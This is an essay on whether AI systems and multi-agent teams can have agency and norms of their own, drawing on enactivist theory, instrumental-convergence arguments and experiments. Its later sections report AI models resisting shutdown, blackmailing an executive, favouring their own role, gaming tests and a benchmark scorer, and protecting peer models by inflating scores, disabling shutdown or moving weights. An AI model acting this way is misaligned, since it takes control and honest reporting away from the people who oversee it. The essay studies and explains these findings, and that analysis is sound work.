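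A group can meet this criterion without maintaining itself. For example, a programmer chooses the actor-critic system's reward, and the system's parts would remain on the disk if it stopped running. A coding team would meet the criterion if it rewrote the app whenever its employer changed the tests, just as a single programmer trying to pass them would. But the team would still rely on other people for hosting and payment, as the earlier table of its processes showed.

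This isn't a fault in the criterion, given its purpose. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has separately, which could be dangerous regardless of who kept them running. One possible use of the criterion is to check whether two models are colluding when they debate to help a human judge. The researchers discuss groups of language models but don't test any.

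### Adding interventions

None of these methods tests all three conditions for minimal agency.

| Method | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer and colleagues' measures | Persistence, but not self-maintenance | Weak evidence from correlations | No |
| Markov blankets | Separation, but not who produces it | No | No |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure | Assumes a boundary or searches for one | Only indirectly | Partly, because persistence is the standard |
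| Synergy | Joint information, but not self-maintenance | No | No |
| Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion | Unified behaviour, but not self-maintenance | Partly, if the group changes how it acts on its surroundings | Finds a goal, but not where it came from |

These statistics would be more useful combined with experiments that damage the group. Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting synergy from locating it, identifying its causes and controlling it. Researchers could start many identical copies of a team of AI agents and use the size-adjusted individuality score to propose which programs, files and accounts make up the individual. In some copies, they could swap the team's notes with those of a similar team, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method suggests, and record both how well the team did its work and whether it was still running months later. If the swap only made the work worse, the notes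 would matter to the team's users but not to its persistence.

In other copies of the team, the researchers could block individual repairs inside the boundary, and do comparable damage outside it as a control, to check whether the parts inside depend on one another. They could then change what the team needs to keep running, without changing its assigned task, and see whether a model that treats the task as the team's goal still predicts the team's behavior.

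## Can a designed system have norms of its own?

A team of AI agents might keep pursuing its assigned task even if the task did nothing to keep the team running. Its only goal would then be the one its users gave it. Whether the team could have a goal of its own depends on where norms come from, and philosophers give three main answers.

### Three accounts of norms

On the organizational account, which enactive researchers favour, a norm is what a system must do to persist. A heart ought to pump because pumping helps maintain the body, which maintains the heart.

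On the selected-effects account, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed, a thing's norms come from what earlier versions of it were selected to do. Hearts ought to pump because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Barandiaran and Egbert call this the mainstream approach.

On the artefact account, a norm is what a maker or user intends, so the same object can be broken for one purpose and good for another.

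| | Organizational account | Selected-effects account | Artefact account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No norm of its own, because heating the room doesn't maintain the thermostat | Holding a set temperature, if manufacturers copied earlier thermostats because they did this | Holding the temperature the user wants |
| Heart | Pumping, because it helps to maintain the body | Pumping, because that is why hearts spread | None, unless somebody made the heart |
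| Trained model | No norm of its own, because good answers don't maintain the model | Producing whatever training reinforced | Doing what the developer or user wants |

The first two accounts agree about the heart, but they can disagree about other traits. Suppose a mutation gives one bacterium a pump that expels a poison. The pump has a function on the organizational account as soon as it helps the bacterium survive, but on the selected-effects account only once it has helped the bacterium's descendants to spread. Barandiaran and Egbert think the selected-effects account puts selection and function in the wrong order, because selection favours a trait for something it already does.

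The selected-effects account better explains why a heart that has never worked ought to pump. On this account, it ought to pump because its predecessors did. An organizational theorist can say that the body needs something to pump its blood, but has more trouble explaining why this particular organ should do it.

For a trained model, the difference between the accounts can matter in practice. Suppose a developer who wants working code rewards a model whenever its code passes some tests, and the model learns to alter the tests. The model fails by the developer's standard but does what training reinforced. Such reinforcement counts as selection only if learning does, since training adjusts one set of weights and doesn't let some models leave more copies than others. On the organizational account, the model neither succeeds nor fails, because the result doesn't affect whether it persists.

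*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the program that scored their benchmark. The agents failed by the standard of the people who set the benchmark. Whether they also failed by the selected-effects standard depends on what their training had reinforced, which the incident alone doesn't show.

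### The argument from borrowed norms

Barandiaran and Egbert observe that the norms of artificial systems have so far always come from a designer, an observer or a user. One might draw the stronger conclusion that a designed system can only have borrowed norms, because its standards come from its designer and a standard that comes from somebody else can't be the system's own.

But organisms have an external origin too. A bacterium inherits its metabolism from a parent cell, and that metabolism is ultimately a product of natural selection. One could reply that natural selection has no intentions, so any norms the bacterium has can't come from a designer.

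This reply fails if somebody can make an organism on purpose. Suppose a chemist assembles a bacterium from chemicals to clean up spilled oil. Like a natural bacterium, it will die if it finds no food. If it ignores the oil and lives on sugar, it will fail at the chemist's task but thrive. It has a norm borrowed from the chemist and a norm of its own, and the two can conflict. Breeders have already produced milder cases. A sheepdog that is afraid of sheep is a failure to the farmer, but food is still good for the dog.

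It is therefore more useful to ask what sustains the norm now than where it came from, since its origin doesn't settle whether it is the system's own. If a thermostat's owner decides she wants a cooler room, what counts as success for the thermostat changes immediately, but the bacterium's needs stay the same if the chemist loses interest in oil.

A trained model may seem to fall in between because its behaviour can outlast anybody's wishes, but the norm behind that behaviour does not. With its weights fixed, a model trained to be polite would stay polite even if everyone who cared about politeness had died, but rudeness would no longer count as a failure for anyone, including the model.

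*Living systems* argues that the dynamics between an organism and its environment don't justify the purposive concepts that enactivists base on them. Even if that is right, the chemist's bacterium still differs from the thermostat, because the bacterium's own activity keeps it in existence.

### Establishing a norm and following it

Following Canguilhem, Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish establishing a norm from following one. In many earlier models of adaptive behaviour, the modeller decided how little food or water a simulated animal could survive on, and the animal had to stay within those limits. Other models derived the limits from metabolism but left out behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted a model that derived the limits from metabolism and also included behaviour.

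Their cell's chemistry establishes the norm. When the food concentration f is 1.4, for example, the cell declines if a, the concentration of its metabolic chemicals, is below about 1.76. To study how a cell might follow the norm, they let it move around a peak of food. In the simpler version, the cell heads straight for the peak and slows down as it approaches. If x is its distance from the peak, then

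f = 2e^(−x²) and dx/dt = −0.1x.

Suppose two cells start where f is 1.4, one with a at 1.7 and the other with a at 1.5. Both are dying, and both move towards the food in the same way. According to the equations, the first cell recovers, while the second dies on the way. If the second cell moved twice as fast, it would recover too.

In Barandiaran and Egbert's terms, a cell is in the adaptive region when its behaviour can save it, and in the futile region when its behaviour can't. These regions depend on the cell's speed and surroundings as well as its chemistry. A cell in the futile region is still following its norm, because it is moving in the right direction, but it isn't doing enough to save itself.

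Another simulation used a less direct kind of movement, based on how *E. coli* swims. One cell went the wrong way twice and survived, while another died although it was heading towards food. We can therefore use the model to tell a mistake from bad luck, which we couldn't do from a record of which cells survived.

Barandiaran and Egbert conclude that norms are "virtual". The figure of 1.76 describes what would happen to the cell under various conditions, but the cell doesn't store it, and it doesn't push the cell in any direction. A reward function, by contrast, is software that alters a model's weights during training. A system can therefore have a norm without storing a target, and finding a target inside a system is not the same as finding a norm of its own.

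They acknowledge the model's limits. The cell responds to food and never to *a*, which works only because more food is always good for it. They add that one could deny that the model meets the individuality and asymmetry conditions, because it has only one self-producing reaction and its surroundings largely determine how it moves.

The model also doesn't show that software could have norms. When *a* reaches zero, the simulated cell is dead, but the program that simulates it is undamaged.

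### Designing the conditions for an agent

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) propose two design principles. A system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description, and it must be able to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to some condition for its viability.

Froese and Ziemke argue that the second principle isn't enough without the first, using a hypothetical robot from Bourgine and Stewart. The robot moves around on a table and must neither stand still nor fall off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on one half of the table. Crossing the middle would then be a failure only for the experimenter, because it would make no difference to the robot. Froese and Ziemke don't think building in a system of values would help either, because the robot would still exist whether it was running or idle.

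The engineer therefore has to design an environment in which an agent forms itself and then behaves as desired, rather than design the agent directly. Froese and Ziemke call this second-order emergence, and they call meeting the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. In their view, the principle requires that the designer have no direct influence on the agent. This rules out designing the agent explicitly. It also rules out evolutionary robotics, in which an algorithm selects among candidate robots, because a designer has to specify at least roughly what the candidates are.

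That requirement is too strong. A chemist who placed every molecule of a bacterium would have had as much direct influence over it as anyone could, yet the bacterium would then maintain itself. Froese and Ziemke's first principle concerns what a system can do, however it came about, so it doesn't support the requirement. The requirement makes more sense as practical advice, because an engineer who writes a survival rule directly into a system will probably end up with something like the robot on the table.

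Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, examine a proposal to build agents with stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, which could provide a basis for norms. This approach doesn't require engineers to create a metabolism. The habits of Egbert's simulated robot are a small example of such patterns.

### When any goal counts as a norm

Some of the literature on AI agents uses the word "normativity" in a much weaker sense. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) develop a typology to help organizations compare AI systems. They draw on the 2009 definition of minimal agency but restate its normativity condition as behaviour "guided by specific goals or objectives". They then combine the definition with one by Floridi and Sanders to get four conditions, which do not include individuality: interactivity,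 autonomy, adaptability and normativity.

Wissuchek and Zschech conclude that systems based on large models meet all four conditions more fully than other kinds of AI. They also say that users initially define these systems' goals, and that people set the goals in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and penalties. On the 2009 definition, the fact that people set the goals would be a reason to doubt that the systems meet the normativity condition. On the weaker version, it doesn't matter who sets the goal, so even a thermostat meets the condition.

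The weaker condition suits their purpose, which they say is to assess how systems function. A company choosing software needs to know whether the software can pursue a goal, not whether the goal is intrinsic. But readers who see the citation may assume that today's systems meet the original condition.

### Where a team's norms come from

By the weaker standard, nearly every multi-agent AI system has norms. To find out whether any are intrinsic, one has to trace each norm to its source and see what keeps it in force. These norms have at least four sources.

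**Training reward** gives a model tendencies, such as being helpful or writing code that passes tests. The developer chose what to reward, and the tendencies persist because the weights don't change after training.

**Written instructions** apply as long as they are in the prompt. If an operator replaces "make the code faster" with "make the code shorter", the team's standard of success changes at once, as a thermostat's does when someone changes the setting.

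**Assigned roles** give members different standards. A model that reviews code does well if it finds faults, but the model that wrote the code does well if there are none. Employees of firms have such roles too, but they may lose their salary if they do badly, whereas a model loses nothing.

When a lead model writes the roles for its workers, no person has written the workers' instructions. But the lead is following instructions it was given, so a worker's norm comes indirectly from those instructions and is not its own.

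**Conventions between models** are the most promising source, because they can arise without anyone having chosen them.

### A convention that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how such conventions form by having language models play a naming game. A group usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

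Each agent's prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximize its own points, and a record of its last five games, including its partners' choices. The prompt didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group. The list of letters was in a new random order each time, so agents couldn't agree by picking the first one.

Groups of each of the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) came to use a single letter, and all but the groups of the oldest Llama did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

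Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3 per cent of the time by their third.

The bias came from how the agents responded to their history. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. If the model had treated the letters alike, an agent with the letters swapped in its history would have chosen Q equally often, but it did so only 45.1 per cent of the time. Differences like this accumulate as agents copy one another's successes.

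Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it was to overturn a convention. They started with a group that had agreed on one letter and added "committed" agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

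### Larger groups and other tests

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) later examined how the outcome depends on group size. They recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups without running the models each time. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

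Passaro and colleagues used the same recorded probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won whatever the network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5 per cent of runs when any agent could meet any other, but "short" won at least 94.5 per cent of runs when each agent had only four fixed partners.

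The network also affected how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a convention. In networks where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the typical threshold was 3 per cent if the committed agents had the most connections, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest. These agents were tables of probabilities rather than running models. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used running models on networks, but only in groups of 16.

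Critics have asked whether the models were coordinating or just reproducing published experiments from their training data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve other models on a range of social experiments. In the naming game, groups at first seemed to agree without negotiation, because the agents all saw the names in the same order and shared a preference among them. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Across 9,115 runs of all the experiments, convention formation was the only finding Bin Tareaf rated as robust.

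### Why the convention isn't the group's own norm

The experiments give good evidence that language models can settle on a convention that nobody designed. But a norm that nobody designed isn't necessarily intrinsic to the system where it appears. For example, a path that people wear across a lawn is undesigned, but it isn't a norm of the lawn's own.

In the naming game, the researchers decided that matching was good and mismatching was bad. The agents only chose letters. If the researchers had awarded points for mismatching instead, a shared letter would have been a failure, even with exactly the same agents.

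The group would also persist without the convention. If the agents stopped agreeing, the program would keep pairing them, and an agent with a negative score would work as well as one with a positive score. When a minority converts a group from Q to M, the agents soon match as often as before. The old convention has disappeared, but the group is no worse off. By contrast, a honeybee colony that lets its brood get too cold loses workers it will need later.

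The convention sustains itself in one respect, since each match gives two agents another reason to repeat the same letter. This makes it stable, as the high thresholds for some letters show. But stability isn't enough to make it a norm, because the attractors in conversations between language models were also stable without being norms.

A convention could become intrinsic if the group depended on it. Suppose a group of programs maintained itself by paying for and repairing the computers it ran on, and could coordinate the repairs only by using a shared message format. If the programs' formats diverged, repairs would fail and the group would deteriorate. Using a shared format would then be a norm of the group's own, even though several formats might work equally well and an engineer might have suggested the first one.

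## Is AI self-preservation the same as self-maintenance?

In several recent experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them. This can look like the effort to persist that enactive researchers see in living things. But a system might act to keep going for at least three different reasons:

- **Precariousness.** A bacterium's existence consists in its activity. If it stops metabolizing, it falls apart.
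- **Another goal.** A chess program that could plan beyond the board would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off in mid-game, because it can't win if it isn't running. That reason would disappear when the game ended.
- **Learning.** Language models learn from text that includes countless stories of people fighting for their lives, and further training may reward them for getting past obstacles. A model could repeat either pattern where it serves no purpose.

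These reasons can combine. Someone may eat lunch because her body needs food, because she has an afternoon's work to finish and because it is one o'clock. But only precariousness would give a system an intrinsic norm, and we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is precarious. A cell without adaptivity is precarious even though it does nothing to save itself, and a program might resist shutdown even though nothing in it would decay if it were switched off.

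### Why many goals might favour staying on

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that rational agents would tend to protect themselves whatever their goals were, because an agent that no longer operates can't pursue anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with many different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would calculate more of them if it stayed on.

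This argument does not depend on how the agent stays intact or where its goal came from, so it applies even to a goal that a user typed in a minute ago.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the idea for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. A small decision tree shows how the proof works. An agent has two options:

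- **Shut down**, which leads to outcome A.
- **Stay on**, and then choose between outcome B and outcome C.

Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up. Its goal can rank the three outcomes in six ways.

| Best outcome | Possible rankings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| A | A-B-C, A-C-B | Shut down |
| B | B-A-C, B-C-A | Stay on |
| C | C-A-B, C-B-A | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six rankings, because swapping A with B in any ranking that has A at the top gives a ranking that favours staying on, and swapping A with C gives another. If nine outcomes were available after staying on and only one after shutting down, the same symmetry would make staying on best for nine tenths of the rankings.

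Turner and colleagues proved that, under similar symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries. They define a state's "power" by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down has a power of 1/2, while a choice between two outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

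This result requires the agent to look ahead. If it cared only about its next state, shutting down and staying on would be equally likely to be best, since each leads to one next state. The result also assumes that the agent chooses optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect towards different outcomes.

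Neither result shows which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to fill this gap by assuming that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that systems generalize from experience. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one.

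The theorem matters for the question of minimal agency because it assumes so little about the agent. It treats shutdown only as a state that the agent can't leave. Nothing in the agent has to run down, so the theorem applies equally to systems that maintain themselves and systems that don't.

### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, survival might be useful to an AI system without being worth what it would take to secure.

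Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it would probably make. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival.

The decision tree illustrates the bias towards later choices, but shutting down doesn't always leave fewer choices. Suppose the agent could hand its work to any one of three successors before shutting down, and each would produce a different outcome. The shutdown branch would then have three outcomes and the other branch two. If each of the five was equally likely to be the agent's favourite, staying on would be best only two times in five.

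One reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire power so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. A better reply is that developers train systems to complete long tasks rather than picking their goals at random, and a system usually can't complete a task after it has shut down. Gallow grants that training for a task makes a desire to perform it more likely, but sets the point aside. If this reply is right, systems are more likely to resist shutdown during such tasks, but that resistance depends on the task.

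Other philosophers question different parts of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove one of Gallow's three biases. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, holds that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that an AI system, like most states, might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else.

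Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, possibly including respecting people's wishes. He compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when asked. The agent can also infer from a shutdown request that somebody thinks it is doing harm. This is a good argument against the view that merely having a goal leads an agent to resist shutdown. Experiments are needed to show whether actual models respond like the dog.

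### Agents that need energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents run by eight language models on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 when it reached a food source. Agents could also reproduce, share energy, or attack others and take their energy. The prompt contained no instruction to survive, but it did include the information that agents would "die" if their energy ran out and that they could "kill" others.

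In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

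The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and one with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path crossed poison that the prompt described as lethal. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions. Masumori and Ikegami interpret refusal as putting survival before the task. But an agent that died on the way couldn't collect the treasure, so turning back might also have served the task.

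Learning from human text explains most of these results best, and Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to such text. Outside the treasure test, the agents had no assigned goal that survival could serve. In a separate test with plenty of food, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, even though this used 150 units of energy and did nothing to keep the parent alive. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o may reflect a genuine survival instinct. If the effect is real, it is evidence against such an instinct, because the sentence changed the story but not the energy rules.

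### Does an energy budget make an agent precarious?

An agent's energy in this simulation is a number that the program checks at each step. An agent with 1 unit left runs on the same model as one with 300 and can reason just as well. The program removes an agent from the grid when its energy falls below zero, but nothing in the agent deteriorates before then. If a programmer deleted that rule, an agent with no energy would carry on as before, so the energy budget represents precariousness without making the agent precarious.

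On the grid, eating raises a number but renews none of the processes that make up the agent. That the grid is a simulation is not the only reason, since Egbert's robot was simulated too and its habits do fade without repetition. So it is more useful to ask whether the scarce resource sustains the agent's processes or only satisfies a rule than to ask whether the agent is simulated.

Real money is an intermediate case. A self-funding agent stops when its money runs out, but somebody can restart it later by paying the bill. A budget would make the agent precarious if the agent used it to rebuild parts that constantly wore out and that enabled it to earn more.

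### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to work through a series of maths problems. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it subverted the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

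According to Thorstad's summary, three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials without an instruction to allow it. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent.

Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. Some models resisted there in up to 97 per cent of trials. This is surprising under any of the three explanations. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports the researchers' view that survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions can't fully explain the resistance. An earlier account of the tests, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, points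 out that models learn to get around obstacles during training.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment that helps separate the explanations. The experiment used a stricter measure, counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if its next action was to trigger the shutdown.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
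| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown has priority | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three conditions, in 500 trials each. If the models had been trying to survive for survival's sake, finishing the maths should have made no difference. The results fit either the instrumental explanation or a learned habit of finishing tasks.

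When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle in 33 per cent of cases without the instruction and 89 per cent with it. A Google DeepMind researcher compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. If the model took the threat to be fictional, both its compliance and its failures to comply are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real shutdown.

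In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one participant distinguishes "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because of the task it has just received, from a general tendency to preserve itself across all tasks. He thinks the experiments show at most the narrow kind, which developers can counter with better instructions. Another participant replies that the same reasons to stay on would arise in every new session, so the danger would be much the same. Both may be right, because a model that repeatedly has reasons to resist shutdown can be dangerous even if it has no lasting drive to preserve itself.

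### Models with no assigned goal

Self-preservation in Anthropic's 2025 tests is harder to explain as a means to another goal. Models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most of the models resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, and some that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

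*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports a repeat of these tests on five newer models, with ten trials per combination of model, scenario and goal. The content of the goal made little difference. Warnings against causing harm did little to prevent it, but a clear order of priorities helped. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never behaved harmfully, while Gemini 3.0 Pro did so most often and tended to treat the scenarios as puzzles. Claude's written reasoning usually identified the scenario as a test, so its lack of harmful behavior may not carry over to real use.

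*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 in which scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress the importance of achieving the goal. This differs from Anthropic's finding about goals, but the studies used different prompts and probably different models, so they needn't contradict each other. Anthropic's result suggests that some models had learned to defend their position even without a task to complete. This result isn't evidence of precariousness, because the models' weights would have been the same whether or not the blackmail worked.

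### Defending whichever system it is told it is

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead of sabotage. They gave 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once in the role of each system. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when in its role, but replacing it when in the role of the new one.

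Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. Rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. When the models had no role, their judgements were closer to those they gave as the replacement, so most of the inconsistency came from defending the old system. The opposite reversal was extremely rare, which rules out random answering.

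A low rate of self-preservation doesn't necessarily indicate good judgement. In a test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let almost any competitor replace it, including some with lower scores.

The same weights produced both sets of answers, and neither decision would have affected those weights. A sentence in the prompt determined which "self" the model defended. No such sentence could make a bacterium seek food for another cell instead of itself. Migliarini and colleagues define "self" as the system's identity in a given context, and in that sense they did measure a bias towards self-preservation. But the model's learned tendency to argue for its assigned role explains that bias better than a need of its own would.

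### Protecting other models

In 2026, Potter and colleagues extended these tests from single models to pairs. Kahn reports that they asked seven models to evaluate another model, or to manage the files containing its weights, at a fictional company. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected it, for example by inflating its scores, interfering with the shutdown or moving its weights without permission. The researchers call this "peer preservation".

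Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a record of working well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling it unethical. Models also protected uncooperative peers, but less often.

Models also disabled their own shutdown mechanisms more often when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31 per cent of trials with a peer and 1 per cent of trials alone. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports similar increases, from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

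Neither the assigned task nor a system's own upkeep explains this behaviour. Protecting the peer meant doing the task badly, and the evaluating model would have kept running without the peer. The models may have learned how decent colleagues behave. Potter and colleagues list role-playing, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm among the possible explanations, but don't rule out a genuine motivation to preserve the peer.

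*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a replication that confirmed the general pattern in five models, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. They found no significant difference in how much four models protected the human and the AI. This doesn't prove that the models protected both equally or explain why they protected either, but it counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AI systems as a group.

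Peer preservation could still be a way for a group to maintain itself, as when honeybee workers care for the brood on which their colony's future depends. The models in these experiments protected humans as well as AI systems, and they protected friendly peers more often than unfriendly ones, but the experiments didn't vary whether anything depended on the peer. A stronger test would use a team in which some members did essential repairs and others did nothing useful. A self-maintaining team should protect the members it depended on, even if they had been unfriendly, and it would have to deteriorate without them.

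### Telling the three reasons apart

Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table covers cases where the assigned task isn't part of the system's own upkeep.

| Change | If the system is precarious and adaptive | If staying on serves a goal | If the behaviour is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it a different task | Upkeep continues | Resistance depends on whether the new task needs it to stay on | Resistance depends on similarity to training |
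| Let it finish the task first | Upkeep continues | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue |
| Remove words like "die" and "survive" but keep the consequences | No change | No change | Resistance falls, if it came from stories |
| Make staying on harm the task | Upkeep continues | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue |
| Block its upkeep but leave the task alone | The system falls apart | No physical change | No physical change |

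Only the last test examines precariousness directly. The others examine why a system behaves as it does.

Some existing experiments come close to these tests. When Google DeepMind let models finish the task, their resistance stopped. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "kill" with milder words in preliminary trials and found similar behaviour, but their published prompts kept "energy" and "die". A stricter version would replace "energy" with "points" and "die" with "leave the list".

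Migliarini and colleagues gave the models a reason to replace the old system by describing it as a security risk that sometimes produced malicious or vulnerable code. Six models still showed the bias in 31 to 78 per cent of cases. The rate was higher than in the original test for three of them and lower for the other three. If the models had defended the old system only because keeping it served the company, the added danger should have reduced the bias more consistently.

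A clearer test would make shutting down the best way to complete the task. For instance, researchers could tell a model that a fresh copy with more memory would take over its notes and finish the maths. A model whose only goal was to complete the task should comply, but one that had learned to avoid interruption might still resist.

### Why the difference matters for safety

A group of programs can resist interruption without being an agent in the enactive sense. Suppose a team of coding programs has a routine that restarts failed workers. If the routine treats an engineer's shutdown of a worker as a failure, it will start another. This can happen even if no program has a goal of surviving and the team doesn't maintain itself. Companies also use models to supervise other models, and peer preservation, in which models protect each other from shutdown, could make those supervisors unreliable.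 Today's AI collectives can therefore pose risks even though they fail the three conditions for minimal agency.

The cause of the resistance affects what people can do about it. If a system resists shutdown because staying on serves a task, they can cancel the task, give shutdown a higher priority or change what the system is trying to achieve. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues train simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, but he objects that this makes the agents less useful. In his example, an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five, but a neutral agent does so only half the time. If the resistance is learned, further training may remove it, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 suggest.

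These remedies might not work on a collective that maintained itself. Suppose a team of agents looked after an app, earned money from it and used the money to rebuild the systems that kept the team running. If people stopped using the app, there would be no reason to keep looking after it. But even if someone cancelled the task, the team would still need income and might find another way to earn it.

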